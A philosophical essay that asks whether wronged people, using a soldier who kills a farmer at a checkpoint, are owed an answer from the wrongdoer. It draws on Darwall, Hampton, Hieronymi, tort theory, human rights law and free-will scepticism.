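A defender can't bridge the gap just by saying that rights matter in themselves, because it doesn't follow that whatever belongs to them matters too. Only friends can betray each other's friendship, but people who value friendship don't have to value the possibility of betrayal. Jonker (2017), in *In Defense of Directed Duties*, avoids this inference by separating three questions: why we owe a duty to one person and not another, what difference it makes that we owe it to her, and what a community would lose by ignoring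 this. He answers the third by saying that a wrongdoer both harms the victim's interests and fails to recognise them. A community that gives her a special place afterwards acknowledges that she can care how other people regard her interests. This is a claim about value, which no definition of a right could establish. It supports premise 2, but premise 1 can be true without it.

Another worry about Darwall's circle is that four ideas defined by one another explain nothing. Feinberg had met the same difficulty, since dictionaries define a claim as an assertion of right and philosophers define a right as a kind of claim. He gave up on a formal definition and described the activity of claiming, which anybody can observe. Darwall's story of the foot likewise shows the ideas in use. "Buyer", "seller" and "sale" are also defined by one another, but anyone who has visited a market understands them.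 The circle can explain the four ideas to people who already make and accept demands, but it can't persuade somebody who accepts none of them. Darwall can tell a person who scrupulously avoids stepping on feet what he leaves out, but the circle gives that person no reason to want what is missing.

A more serious difficulty concerns what a demand adds. Darwall claims that addressing someone second-personally gives him a reason he would not otherwise have had, and that all moral obligation is second-personal in this way. *Rights and the second-person standpoint* argues that these two claims create a dilemma. In the foot example, if the woman's demand creates the man's obligation, he does nothing wrong until she speaks. If he was already obliged to keep off her foot, her demand seems only to remind him of that obligation.

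Darwall denies that a man is obliged to get off a woman's foot only because she demands it. Otherwise, people would be free to step on your feet until you told them not to. According to Schaab, Darwall holds that a demand obliges someone only if it satisfies Kant's test of whether a principle could be a law for everyone. In Darwall's view, the man is obliged before anyone speaks because the moral community already demands that he move. The reviewer questions whether a moral community can demand anything. Several strangers who are each out in a snowstorm can truly say "we are in a snowstorm", but this "we" is not a group that could make a demand. Two children playing patty-cake do form such a group, because they can play only if both think they are playing together. Humanity as a whole looks more like the strangers than the children.

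This is a problem for Darwall's explanation of obligation, but much less of one for premise 1. The woman can have both a right and the standing to insist on it, even if her insistence doesn't create the right.

### Right-holders who cannot claim

Giselsson notes that Darwall admits his book's definition of a person leaves out infants and people with cognitive impairments. In *Bipolar Obligation*, Darwall allows that people may owe duties to very young children and to animals, but he sets these cases aside. The argument about delegation can't set them aside, because it has to cover the farmer's baby daughter on his lap as well as the farmer.

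One reply is that a person can have standing without being able to use it. On Feinberg's account, having a claim means being in a position to claim, and a person can be in that position without knowing it, like an heir who has never heard of the will. In his umbrella example, a representative can also claim for the owner. A guardian can therefore demand an answer in the baby's name, much as trustees act for children in matters of property.

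But unlike an adult who hires a lawyer, the baby has not chosen her guardian and cannot dismiss him, so his authority has to come from the law or from her own interests. It is also narrower than an adult's authority over her own complaint. A woman can let off the man who stepped on her foot for any reason or none, but if the baby survives with an injury and her guardian drops her complaint as a favour to the soldier, he wrongs her. The guardian can press for an answer, but he is not really free to forgo one. Darwall treats that freedom as central to a right-holder's individual authority.

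Darwall says that children gain standing as they mature, and that parents may treat them as if they already have it because this helps them acquire it. This helps to account for the standing of a healthy child who grows up, but not that of a person whose disability means she will never make a claim, or of a baby whom the soldier kills.

Another reply is that everybody in the moral community has the authority to blame the soldier for shooting a baby, so she doesn't need to do it herself. But this alone doesn't explain why the soldier owed his duty to the baby. People in Nowheresville could also all condemn the shooting as a breach of the law without thinking that anyone had wronged *her*. According to Jonker, the duty is owed to the person whose interests ground the complaint that justifies it, and a baby plainly has an interest in not being shot. Wallace, too, counts human beings who never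 develop the capacity for normative thought among those whom others can wrong. The baby's interests then determine whom the soldier wronged, and other people can demand the answer on her behalf.

This seems the best reply, but it doesn't fully solve the problem. Jonker's explanation of why directed duties matter depends on a person's ability to care how others regard her interests, which a newborn lacks. Feinberg's suggestion linking dignity to the capacity to assert claims has the same limit. Trustees and communities can make the demand for her, but they can't give her the capacity that was supposed to make the demand an expression of dignity. A defender of premise 2 would have to say that the baby has dignity because she holds rights, regardless of who asserts them for her.

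Giselsson proposes dropping the condition of individual rationality. She points out that nations hold one another accountable, and that an invaded people assume the invaders must answer to them. She thinks this practice includes a standard by which every human being has equal worth, including those who can't reason. But a nation can demand an answer for the loss of its babies in the same way it demands one for the loss of its ships. The demand expresses a baby's own worth only if the nation already regards her as someone the invaders wronged.

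The dead are a different case, because most of them could once have made claims for themselves. Feinberg, in *The Rights of Animals and Unborn Generations*, argues that our remote descendants have rights against us, though they cannot claim anything now. Wallace similarly thinks we owe it to future people to leave them a habitable planet. Many of those who wrong future people will be dead before their victims can complain. If those future people still have claims against us, one person can owe another something even if the two could never meet. The farmer's case is easier in one respect, since he was alive and held his right when the soldier fired.

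The farmer's widow can speak in his name, and also in her own, because the soldier took her husband from her. But she cannot forgive the soldier on her husband's behalf. If Darwall is right that only the victim can decide whether to forgive, the farmer's authority to do so ended when he died.

So premise 1 needs a small amendment. A right includes standing to demand an answer, and the right-holder *or someone acting in his name* can use that standing. With that change, the premise covers the baby, the person with a severe disability and the dead farmer, though a representative can do less for them than an adult can do for herself.

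### Standing without punishment

Premise 1 may entitle someone to only a fairly modest answer. Darwall says that a person who is answerable to another may have to comply with her demand, or may only have to give it "consideration or something similar". Someone who has violated a right owes more than that. Darwall says that Mugabe would have to accept that the dissidents' complaints were justified and communicate this to them, not just sit through the complaints and let them vent. The soldier would owe the widow at least the same acknowledgment.

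She may also be entitled to a hearing before anyone knows whether the soldier violated a right. Feinberg describes a weaker kind of claim, in which a person has enough evidence for a plausible case but not a conclusive one. Such a case gives her a right to fair consideration, even if she loses. A soldier with a good excuse could then meet his obligation to her by explaining that excuse.

None of this requires punishment. Schaab points out that on Darwall's account, an agent can be accountable without being liable to any sanction, because accountability means that blame or resentment is apt if he fails in his duty without excuse. Darwall also notes that although anyone may feel blame towards a wrongdoer, it doesn't follow that anyone may express it publicly. The standing to demand an answer doesn't settle whether the soldier should also pay compensation or go to prison, which depends on what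 wrongdoers owe afterwards.

Punishment can also happen without this standing. The ruler of Nowheresville could imprison the soldier for ignoring the order to fire a warning shot, and the widow would still have no right to ask the soldier why he did it.

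## What a wronged person is owed afterwards

Nothing the soldier says can bring the farmer back. If only the loss mattered, the army would owe the widow nothing beyond whatever help money could give her. The American philosopher Jean Hampton thought that a wrong also contains an insult, which remains after the army pays. If she is right, rectification, or putting a wrong right afterwards, has to address the insult too. That would support premise 2 by giving a reason why it matters that the widow can use her standing.

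### The insult in an injury

Hampton at first defended punishment as a way of morally educating the offender. Dagger (2011) recounts in *Jean Hampton's Theory of Punishment* that she gave this up partly because many criminals would never learn the lesson and partly because the theory neglected their victims. She came to think that a criminal treats his victim as worth less than himself, and that the law should reaffirm the victim's worth. Retribution, she wrote, "is about denying a false claim of relative value".

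The wrongdoer need not have any such comparison in mind. Gero (2010), in *Moral Injury and the Puzzle of Immunity-Violation*, explains that for Hampton, social rules give acts their meanings. The soldier may never have asked himself what a farmer's life is worth. But he had time to look again and didn't bother, and anyone who knows that can see how little the farmer's life mattered to him.

Hampton called the resulting damage a moral injury. According to *The Intrinsic Worth of Persons*, Matravers's review of her collected essays, a person suffers this injury when a wrong stops him getting what his value entitles him to, or conveys that he is worth far less than he is. The right response, which Hampton called retribution, rejects the wrongdoer's claim to superiority and confirms that he and the victim are equals. She meant something wider than punishment, and Matravers thinks she left unsettled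 how it relates to prison and other hard treatment. A hearing in which the soldier has to explain himself could therefore count as retribution.

It is less clear what the response repairs. Brennan (2019) discusses a related problem in J. M. Bernstein's work on torture. If human worth is inviolable, torture can only appear to damage the victim's standing as a person. Bernstein concludes that people give one another their worth through mutual recognition, so they can lose it. Brennan replies that such worth must first be built up, which raises the question of what standing anyone has before that. Hampton believed in intrinsic worth, so she has to say that the farmer is worth as much after the shot as before. On her view, the response must repair other people's acknowledgement of that worth.

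This threatens to make accountability a mere means again. If the trouble is that onlookers now think less of farmers, a hearing is good because it changes their minds, and a poster campaign might change more of them. Gero describes an alternative from Elizabeth Anderson and Richard Pildes, on which an act wrongs a person if it expresses the wrong attitude to his value, whether or not it does any damage. A response to the act could matter in the same way. A handshake is itself a greeting, not a cause of one, and making the soldier answer could likewise be the denial of his insult, whatever anybody thinks afterwards. Premise 2 needs this version of the theory, although Hampton's own talk of damage to the victim's value fits the other version better.

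Hampton described punishment as the victim's defeat of the wrongdoer, which the state may carry out as the victim's agent. Dagger also asks what makes the state the victim's agent. A prosecutor who charges the soldier in order to restore discipline isn't acting for the widow, even if she would have wanted the same sentence.

### Resentment as protest

The philosopher Pamela Hieronymi reaches a similar idea by asking how anyone can reasonably forgive. A woman who forgives her husband's infidelity without compromising herself still believes that he did wrong, that he is a responsible person whose conduct matters, and that she deserved better. Those beliefs seem to be what justified her resentment, so it is unclear what could make it reasonable for her to stop resenting him.

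Hieronymi answers that resentment also rests on a belief that the past act still makes a claim, namely that people may treat the wife this way. The claim stands until something marks the act as wrong, and her resentment is a protest against it. Suppose her husband denies that he did anything wrong, and their friends are reluctant to say that he did. She may understand his motives, pity him for the mess he has made of his life and wish him well. She still can't forgive him, because giving up her anger would look like conceding that what he did was acceptable. If he sincerely apologises, he withdraws the claim and she has nothing left to protest against.

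A wronged person need not want the wrongdoer to suffer, and any pain he feels at being found out won't help her. His apology doesn't have to make her safer either. Hieronymi points out that she can accept that he is sincere without trusting him never to do it again. If apologies mattered only as protection, one from an unreliable man would be nearly worthless. This is some evidence that wronged people want more than security from a wrongdoer's answer, although the apology may also comfort her.

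Hieronymi's account gives weaker support to the idea that the wrongdoer himself must answer. She lists apology, punishment, restitution and condemnation among the things that can mark an act as wrong, and other people can condemn the soldier even if he says nothing. But they can't withdraw his claim for him. Similarly, when a newspaper libels a man, a rival paper can print the truth, but the first paper is still asserting the libel until it retracts it.

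Accidents raise no such problem, because nobody makes a claim through them. The weapon that mistook pipe for rockets expressed no view of the farmer's worth. Hampton's and Hieronymi's theories therefore offer little to the widow in the weapon case, unless the decision to put a weapon there was itself an insult. Farmers could reasonably take offence if the army posted soldiers on the roads that its own families use and machines on the roads that farmers use, but the insult would be harder to find if machines guarded every road.

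### A lawsuit and an insurance payment

Tort law, which covers private suits over injuries, already gives wronged people a way to make someone answer for the wrong. The legal philosopher Jules Coleman sees it as a matter of corrective justice, meaning that someone who wrongfully causes a loss has a duty to repair it. In *Recognizing Wrongs*, John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky argue instead for civil recourse theory, which holds that a wrong gives the victim a power to bring the wrongdoer before a court to answer for it. On their view, the wrongdoer has no legal duty to pay until the victim has used that power and won. The state must provide this power, they argue, because no one would have reason to accept the authority of a state that gave them no means of vindicating their rights.

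The theory explains why the law generally lets only the victim or her representative sue. If the purpose were deterrence, the law might as well let anyone with good evidence sue, or send the damages to the treasury. Encarnacion (2022) makes this point about punitive damages, the extra sums that American juries can award for egregious wrongs. Deterrence and retribution are reasons to take the money from the defendant, but not to give it to the plaintiff.

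Suppose an insurer pays the widow exactly what a court would have awarded, within a week, without a trial and without asking her to prove anything. If the only question is who should repair the harm, she has little to complain about. But on the civil recourse theory she has still missed out on something, because the soldier never had to answer her claim.

Many claimants seem to want accountability as well as money. *Civil Recourse as Mutual Accountability* (Darwall and Darwall, 2011) cites work by Tom Tyler and Hulda Thorisdottir on the fund that the United States set up after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which offered families money if they gave up suing the airlines. Tyler and Thorisdottir thought compensation was generally a poor substitute for accountability. *Remedies and Respect* (Bayefsky, 2021) gives "I just wanted the defendants to admit they were wrong" as an example of what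 plaintiffs say. But people can want things that nobody owes them, and Bayefsky also describes an influential line of reasoning in the American federal courts that judges should change the parties' material circumstances and not try to provide moral satisfaction.

If the widow wants revenge, it would be hard to argue that anyone owes it to her. Zipursky writes that punitive damages allow a plaintiff to be vindictive. Darwall and Darwall think this view is mistaken and belongs to cultures of honour, where an insult lowers a man's status until he returns it. They make the same complaint about Hampton's theory, in which punishment humbles the wrongdoer to raise the victim. A plaintiff who holds someone accountable demands respect while showing it. The defendant gets to reply, and the court judges both of them by standards that apply to everyone. On Darwall and Darwall's reading, the lawsuit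 expresses an authority that each party has over the other.

Darwall and Darwall also help to show that when the insurer pays, the wrongdoer still hasn't answered to the victim. Arthur Ripstein, who defends a version of corrective justice based on Kant's theory of right, holds that damages restore to the victim something to which she never lost her right. Darwall and Darwall object that a right of this kind only permits her to use force to get it back. If the widow could lawfully take the money from the soldier's bank account while he slept, he would have no complaint, but he would not have answered to her. In another of their examples, a victim comes across a sincere confession in the wrongdoer's diary. She now knows that he is sorry, but she hasn't received an apology, because he didn't address the confession to her.

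A rule of strict liability could put the widow of someone killed by the weapon in the same position as the insured widow. If the weapon's owner had to pay for every mistaken death, however careful he had been, she would get a court judgement and a cheque, but not an answer from someone who had wronged her. Goldberg and Zipursky concede that their theory probably can't account for the uncommon cases in which courts make people pay even though they violated no legal standard.

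The theory's critics mostly question its scope. Dougherty and Frick (2021), in *Morality and Institutional Detail in the Law of Torts*, advise Goldberg and Zipursky to argue separately for having some institution of recourse and for its details, such as leaving victims to start the proceedings themselves. *The Circumstances of Civil Recourse* (2021) argues that only a moderately unjust society needs such an institution. A nearly ideal society needs corrective justice instead, and in a very unjust one tort law has at best an instrumental justification. Both criticisms are compatible with premise 2, which doesn't say that the widow must have access to a court. A reviewer of *Recognizing Wrongs* objects, more basically, that Goldberg and Zipursky take the rights in tort law from conventional morality and so leave them unjustified. The same objection applies to anyone who defends premise 2 by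 pointing to the law, because lawsuits show only that many societies treat an answer as owed to the victim, and those societies could be wrong.

### Killings in human rights law

On 12 September 1981, several heavily armed men in civilian clothes kidnapped a student, Manfredo Velásquez, from a car park in Tegucigalpa, the capital of Honduras. Three petitions asking the courts to order that he be brought before them failed, as did two criminal complaints. In 1988 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights found that officials had carried out his disappearance or acquiesced in it. Between 100 and 150 people disappeared in Honduras from 1981 to 1984.

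The court described human rights as attributes of human dignity that stand above the power of the state. It held that states must prevent, investigate and punish violations and, if possible, restore the right and compensate for the damage. It added that the duty to investigate lasts as long as the missing person's fate is uncertain. Even if the law rules out punishing the individuals responsible, the state must use the means it has to tell the relatives what happened and where the remains are. Lawyers now describe what the relatives are owed as a right to the truth.

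Prevention fairly easily explains the duty to punish. It explains much less well the duty to tell a family where their relative is buried, since the killers may be beyond punishment and the practice may have stopped years before. An instrumentalist could reply that secret graves protect murderers, so requiring states to open them makes murder riskier. That is probably true, but it doesn't explain well why the state must tell the *family*, when it could tell a prosecutor or a newspaper.

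Article 2(3) of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty, requires states to provide an effective remedy to people whose rights they violate. In its 2018 general comment on the right to life, the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, derives a duty to investigate killings partly from this article. One purpose it gives for an investigation, learning lessons so that violations don't recur, is plainly about prevention. Another, avoiding a denial of justice, concerns the people seeking it. A third, preventing impunity, could be about either.

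The committee's detailed requirements distinguish the two kinds of purpose more clearly than its list does. It says states should disclose relevant details to the next of kin, let them present new evidence and give them legal standing in the investigation. Where possible, a representative of the relatives should be present at the autopsy. The state should also establish why its forces targeted the people they did. An air crash investigator can find a faulty valve and prevent another crash without giving the passengers' families any standing. The relatives' role in investigating a killing makes more sense if somebody owes them an account of it. In a decision on an individual complaint, the UN Human Rights Committee likewise called criminal investigation and prosecution necessary remedies for violations of rights such as the right to life, and a remedy is something an injured person receives.

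But relatives don't control the process. The state should open an investigation on its own initiative where appropriate, so a widow who would rather let the matter rest can't simply call it off as she could a lawsuit. Kelly (2023), in *Accountability in Criminal Justice*, warns against overlooking the gap between criminal law's political function and the moral practice of holding people personally to account. A trial might meet all the public's needs without anyone putting the widow's question to the soldier.

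These rules show that lawyers who openly aimed at prevention still thought they had to describe the answer as something owed to the victims. But the rules do not refute the indirect consequentialist, who can say that international law gives families rights because governments that must answer to families kill fewer people.

### A declaration in place of an answer

In 2006 Britain pardoned just over 300 soldiers whom it had executed for desertion, cowardice and similar offences in the First World War. Relatives had campaigned for years to get the pardons, even though the officers responsible were long dead and nobody was held to account. If the aim is to deny an insult, perhaps the army could do the same for the farmer by announcing that his life was worth as much as anybody's and putting up a monument at the checkpoint.

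Hieronymi's account suggests, correctly, that a monument can contradict the soldier's claim but can't withdraw it. A hearing can't force him to withdraw it either, because he may answer all the widow's questions and remain just as contemptuous.

A better reply is that the insult includes the idea that a soldier doesn't have to answer to people like the farmer. That idea remains true in practice if the army puts up its monument but lets the soldier ignore the widow, just as women remain unequal members of a club that declares them equal on a plaque but doesn't let them vote. To deny this part of the insult, the army has to make the soldier answer.

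The reply works only for someone who already thinks equal standing includes the authority to demand an answer. Someone who thinks equal standing means that every life counts equally could be satisfied with the monument, provided the army also took as much care over farmers' lives as over others'. So Hampton's theory can't support premise 2 on its own. It explains why a wrong needs a response, but we need something like Darwall's idea of dignity to explain why the response should be accountability.

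### Amnesties

An amnesty removes the threat of punishment, and often the perpetrator's obligation to explain what they did. The UN Human Rights Committee holds in a general comment that a state which grants an amnesty for intentional killings normally breaches its duties to protect life and to give victims a remedy. But amnesties differ in what perpetrators must do to receive them. In 1978 Chile's military government granted one for most crimes committed since its 1973 coup, without requiring the perpetrators to disclose anything. After apartheid, South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission offered amnesty only to people who applied individually, had acted for political reasons and told the whole truth about what they had done. Many of them gave their accounts in public, and victims or their families could oppose the application.

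If victims were owed the wrongdoer's suffering, South Africa and Chile failed them about equally. If they were owed an answer, Chile failed them more, because it gave them none while South Africa gave them a good part of one. The second description seems closer to the truth, which suggests that punishment is not the core of what a wronged person is owed.

But South Africa's amnesty also took away the power of victims and their families to sue, whether they agreed or not, because it protected successful applicants from civil suits as well as prosecution. The widow of Steve Biko, an activist who died in police custody in 1977, was among those who challenged the law in the Constitutional Court and lost in 1996. On the civil recourse theory, the state had traded away a power to sue that belonged to her. Applicants also didn't have to express remorse. On Hieronymi's account, a man could describe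 a murder in full and receive amnesty without withdrawing the claim his act had made, that his victim could be treated that way.

The usual defence of such amnesties is that they make peace possible. This may well justify them, but it doesn't show that the families had no claim, because a state can be justified in leaving a valid claim unmet.

### When the victim is dead

In a *Harvard Civil Rights-Civil Liberties Law Review* article on restorative justice after murder, Roberts (2023) calls the dead victim the elephant in the room. Nobody can apologise to the farmer or compensate him. In the Velásquez case, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights ordered Honduras to compensate the next of kin, and the remedy in the general comment is likewise for victims "and their relatives". One could conclude that everything owed after a killing is owed to the survivors.

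Survivors can't be the only people with a claim. If they were, and the farmer had no living relatives, the soldier who shot him would have nobody to answer to, and killing a man without a family would be less serious than killing a man with one. Hieronymi's theory could be extended to cover the farmer himself. The claim that he could be treated like this is about him, just as a lie about a dead man is still about that man. It is as false after his death as before, and the soldier can still take it back.

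Taking it back may not do anything for the farmer. Someone who thinks nothing can be good or bad for the dead will say it only makes the living feel better. A defender of premise 2 could reply that respecting a person doesn't have to benefit him, as when people keep a promise to a friend who has died. That is plausible about respect, but it is less clear that the soldier can still give the farmer what he owes him when there is no one left to receive it.

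The bachelor has a more secure claim, based on an interest he had while alive. Each time he drove up to the checkpoint, he had an interest in the soldiers having to answer for his death if they killed him, whether or not he left a widow to ask them. The committee's rule that states should investigate on their own initiative protects that interest. If the army closes the file because nobody has asked about him, he never had that protection, even on the evenings when the soldiers let him through.

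## Respect for the person called to account, and the case against blame

When the soldier is called to account, he has to face the widow and explain what may be the worst thing he has ever done, and he may go to prison afterwards. If this degrades him, premise 2 is hard to defend, because it rests on the equal standing of persons and he is a person too. Several philosophers have argued that holding a man to account respects him, and that treating him as someone who can't answer for what he does would be more insulting.

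### Punishment as an honour

The best-known version of this idea is in Hegel's *Philosophy of Right*. Hegel objected to theories that justify punishment by its effects. He wrote that basing punishment on threats treats a man like a dog at which somebody lifts a stick. A rational being's act implies a general rule, so by acting the criminal lays down a law that he recognises, and the state may apply that law to him. He is "honoured as a rational being" by being punished. A state that punishes him only to deter or reform him, or to make him harmless like a dangerous animal, does not honour him.

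The rule implied by the soldier's act doesn't lead directly to a fitting penalty. His act may imply a rule such as "a soldier need not look twice before he shoots", but applying that rule to him would mean shooting him carelessly, which would not honour him. Hegel avoids most such results by requiring only that crime and punishment match in "value", though he insists on death for murder. Hegel's premise more directly supports asking the soldier for his reasons, because a man can have reasons for his actions that a dog can't.

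Hegel's theory also supports the widow's claim less than premise 2 requires. He thought that people who avenge their own wrongs tend to go too far, which can provoke further revenge for generations. He therefore wanted judges who act for everyone, and he thought that laws letting individuals decide whether to prosecute still contained an element of revenge. In his theory, the state respects the criminal, but the victim's authority has no role.

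The American philosopher Herbert Morris argued that punishment, which Hegel saw as honouring the criminal, is something people have a right to. His 1968 essay "Persons and Punishment" compares a society that punishes people for what they choose to do with one that treats harmful conduct as a symptom and tries to cure it. According to Pomona College's *The right to punishment*, another set of class notes, Morris derives the right to punishment from the right to be treated as a person. He holds that this second right is inalienable and absolute, and that anyone who denies it implicitly denies all other rights.

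Suppose army doctors diagnose the soldier with a vigilance disorder. They don't ask why he failed to look again, because they attribute the failure to a condition rather than a reason. They may keep him until he is cured, which could take a month or the rest of his life, and they could have detained him before he shot anybody. He might well prefer a year in prison. But the doctors' mistake is that they never treat his conduct as his own, and a hearing would correct that even if it ended without any penalty. Morris's comparison is therefore a better argument for accountability than for punishment. *Right to Be Punished?* argues that there is no right to be punished, even on the theory that rights protect their holders' interests.

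### Reasoning with someone and managing him

Strawson, whose lecture also contains the complaint that usefulness is the wrong sort of basis for blame, calls the doctors' approach the "objective attitude", in which one person sees another as something to be "managed or handled or cured or trained". Someone who takes this attitude to a person can fight him, and even negotiate with him, but can't quarrel or reason with him. People who take the opposite attitude, which Strawson calls participant, are open to feeling resentment, gratitude and forgiveness towards each other.

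The contrast also appears in the excuses people make. Someone who says "He didn't know" is asking the widow to think differently about the shot but still to expect some concern for others from the soldier, whereas someone who says "He's only a child" is asking her to stop expecting it. The soldier can offer his ignorance as an answer, and she can dispute it, but if his lawyers say instead that his mind is deranged, she has nothing left to discuss with him.

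Managing people isn't always insulting. Strawson notes that we sometimes take the objective attitude towards normal adults, to help us set policy or to get relief from the strains of involvement. An officer who works out how long sentries can stay alert doesn't wrong them. The attitude becomes disrespectful when it is the only one anybody takes towards someone who could have explained themselves.

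This still doesn't show that reasoning with the soldier has value apart from its effects. McGeer (2014) reads Strawson as a consequentialist. Strawson says that if we could choose whether to keep the participant attitudes, the only rational way to choose would be to weigh the gains and losses to human life.

### A trial that could end without a sentence

Antony Duff, a British philosopher of criminal law, wrote his first book on how to justify punishment, but in Papageorgiou, Kioupis and Tzannetaki's *A discussion with Professors Antony Duff and Sandra Marshall* (2018) he explains why he now thinks it was a mistake to start there. He now thinks criminal law first declares which wrongs concern all citizens, then calls those who commit them to account. On this view, a trial does justice to the victim by acknowledging the wrong, and it treats the defendant as a responsible citizen by asking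 him to answer for it. Duff can imagine a criminal law without punishment, in which the court tells a guilty man to recognise his wrong and apologise, and then lets him go.

Duff defends adding a punishment by comparing it with gratitude. Someone who has received a great kindness may give a present or a dinner as well as saying thank you, to show that they are serious. A fine or unpaid community work can likewise give weight to an apology. *Defending a Communicative Theory of Punishment* revises Duff's theory so that the burden of punishment consists of amends that offenders ought to make. But a present shows gratitude because the giver chose to give it, and courts give offenders little choice about their punishment.

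Duff replies that the law should require only the ritual of apology, without any inquiry into whether the offender means it. He once thought that punishment should aim at repentance, but now stresses that a liberal state leaves the offender free to reject its message. Papageorgiou presses him on Arthur Koestler's novel *Darkness at Noon*, where a Stalinist regime turns penance into political re-education. Duff's distinction between performing an apology and meaning it separates his courts from Koestler's, but it also weakens the comparison with gratitude, since a compulsory ritual that nobody has to mean is little evidence of whether the soldier is serious.

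Duff doesn't think existing courts live up to the ideal. Duff (1991) concluded that our legal system can't justify punishment, and Duff (2024) accepts that even communicative punishment will probably always work partly as a deterrent. These doubts don't undermine his account of the trial, because its reasons for calling the soldier to answer don't depend on what happens to him next. But the account doesn't give the widow a special place. Marshall says in the same interview that defendants answer to their fellow citizens, and the widow is only one of them.

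### Quarantine instead of desert

Derk Pereboom and Gregg Caruso deny that anyone deserves blame in what they call the basic sense. According to Pereboom's definition, which Nelkin quotes in *Free Will Skepticism and Obligation Skepticism*, a person deserves blame in this sense if she deserves it just because she did something she understood to be wrong, regardless of any good the blame may do or any rules people have agreed on. By contrast, a student who hands in an essay late may deserve a lower mark, but only because the teacher has a useful or fair rule about lateness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism About Moral Responsibility* isolates basic desert with the example of a judge in the afterlife. Punishing the dead can't improve or deter anybody, so only basic desert could justify treating some of them worse than others.

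According to Caruso's *Précis of Derk Pereboom's Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life*, the sceptics' main premise is that what we do and the way we are ultimately result from factors beyond our control. If earlier events determined that the soldier would not look again, he wasn't the source of his failure in the way that basic desert requires. Chance wouldn't make him the source either, because if the odds were even and he happened not to look, nothing about him settled the matter. Pereboom thinks people could deserve blame only if they could cause their decisions as agents, over and above the events going on in them. He thinks the evidence is against their having this power.

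Many philosophers reply that a person who acts for their own reasons, without being forced, is free enough to deserve blame. That dispute is very old, and the dignity argument would be weak if it depended on resolving it.

Even if no one deserves punishment, society still has to protect itself. It may confine the carrier of a dangerous disease, though she has done nothing wrong, because other people have a right to defend themselves. Pereboom thinks it may confine dangerous offenders for the same reason. People who punish, as he defines it, intend to harm the offender, whereas people who quarantine him only foresee that confinement will harm him. Pereboom is wary of justifying punishment by deterrence because it seems to use people for others' benefit without their consent, although he later allowed somewhat harsher penalties in restricted cases.

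Hegel would have called this making an animal harmless, which seems unfair because a hospital can isolate a patient while explaining its reasons and asking for her cooperation. Morris's worry is more serious. A hospital doesn't wait for a carrier to infect somebody before isolating her, so it is unclear why the army should wait for a careless soldier to shoot somebody before detaining him. Pereboom tries to rule out such early detention, but the comparison with disease makes that harder.

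Quarantine also does little for the widow. The soldier is dangerous only at a checkpoint with a rifle. Once the army moves him to a desk, self-defence is no reason to do anything more about him.

### Payback and rank

The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum argues against anger without relying on doubts about free will. In *Anger and Forgiveness* (2016), she says that anger ordinarily includes a wish that the wrongdoer should suffer, and that this wish is mistaken in one of two ways. The widow may feel that the soldier's suffering would somehow make up for her loss. Nussbaum calls this magical thinking, because prison won't bring the farmer back. Or the widow may feel that the soldier lowered her rank. Humiliating him really could raise her above him, but Nussbaum thinks that wanting this means caring too much about rank. She thinks a reasonable person soon turns from anger to asking what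 would do some good. The only anger she fully accepts is the thought that something is outrageous and somebody should do something about it.

Nussbaum is also suspicious of apologies, at least when the victim makes the wrongdoer grovel before she will forgive him. Some people who say they want accountability probably do want the wrongdoer to grovel. Darwall and Darwall made a similar complaint about Hampton's theory, in which punishment humbles the wrongdoer. But equal standing differs from rank, because the widow can have it without the soldier losing his. If she asks for his reasons, she also has to listen to them, and she may have to admit that he has a good excuse. She can also want to know why he didn't look again without wanting him to suffer.

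In his later book, *Wrongdoing and the Moral Emotions* (2021), Pereboom proposes replacing anger with moral protest, which aims at reform and reconciliation. His models are Gandhi and Martin Luther King. In her review of the book for *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, Hieronymi answers that a person can be angry without seeking either retribution or some future good. Her example is a man who complains that promoting women at the same rate as men means lowering standards. His self-esteem depends on thinking this way, and she doesn't believe he could stop. She resents his disrespect anyway, without trying to punish or improve him, just as she would distrust an unreliable person who couldn't become reliable.

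Pereboom also cites studies in which angry responses tend to make things worse. Hieronymi suggests that people could learn to be less defensive when others are angry with them. She may be right, but even if Pereboom is right about anger, the widow can ask her question calmly.

### What remains without desert

Most of accountability survives these criticisms. The soldier can explain what he saw and why he fired, whether or not he deserves to suffer for it. He can acknowledge that the shot was wrong. He can also apologise and take back the disrespect, since Hieronymi's example suggests that disrespect is still disrespect when a person couldn't have avoided it. And he can help to repair what can be repaired, as a debtor can repay a loan without anybody thinking that he deserves to be poorer.

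Pereboom himself keeps a kind of blame that includes much of this. According to Nelkin, he thinks we may ask wrongdoers to explain their reasoning, tell them they did wrong and ask them to try to change, for the sake of moral formation, protection and reconciliation. In practice, then, Pereboom and Duff would both let someone ask the soldier why he fired.

Nelkin thinks that losing obligation would threaten what people value most more than losing desert would. Pereboom accepts that "ought" implies "can", so nobody ought to do what they can't do. If determinism is true and means that the soldier couldn't have looked again, then it isn't true that he ought to have. Pereboom can still say that it would have been better if he had, and can recommend that he look again next time. But the farmer's right not to be shot seems to require others to have a duty not to shoot him. Nelkin asks whether anyone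 could have rights in a world where nobody could have duties, and adds that believing in chance instead of determinism may not help.

If we give up duties, we must also give up premise 1, since nobody could violate a right or owe an answer for doing so. Pereboom's case for quarantine faces the same problem, because it relies on a right to self-defence. The natural reply is that the soldier *could* have looked again in the sense that matters for duty, since he had the time and the scope, and nobody was stopping him. A defender of accountability can say this without claiming that the soldier deserves to suffer. Nelkin also mentions, and finds appealing, a view on which wrongdoers incur a duty to put things right. On that view, the soldier's obligation to the widow could play the role that desert plays in retributive theories.

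### Whether an answer is only a means

We can use Pereboom's three aims to test premise 2. Suppose the army achieves all of them without anyone answering for what happened. A training course makes the soldier careful, a desk job keeps him away from rifles, and a counsellor visits the widow until she bears no ill will towards anyone. She then calmly says that the soldier still owes her an explanation. If explanations matter only as a means to Pereboom's aims, she is mistaken, because those aims have already been achieved.

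I think that many people would side with her, and Strawson's contrast helps to explain why.

The army has managed her, much as the doctors managed the soldier. It treated her grievance as a condition to relieve, without considering whether it was justified. A sceptic can reply that real counsellors rarely succeed so completely, and that readers may doubt the story without realising it.

Pereboom could also widen the list of aims. Nelkin reports that he is inclined to count respect for fundamental rights among the good consequences of an act, and he might count answering the widow among them too. But even if answering her is a good consequence, it doesn't follow that the soldier owes her an answer. Nelkin borrows an analogy from the philosopher Philippa Foot, who contrasted "don't shout" with "see to it that there is no shouting", which someone might do by shouting. If the soldier owes the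 widow an answer, his duty is like "don't shout", and he can't fulfil it by arranging for two other widows to get answers.

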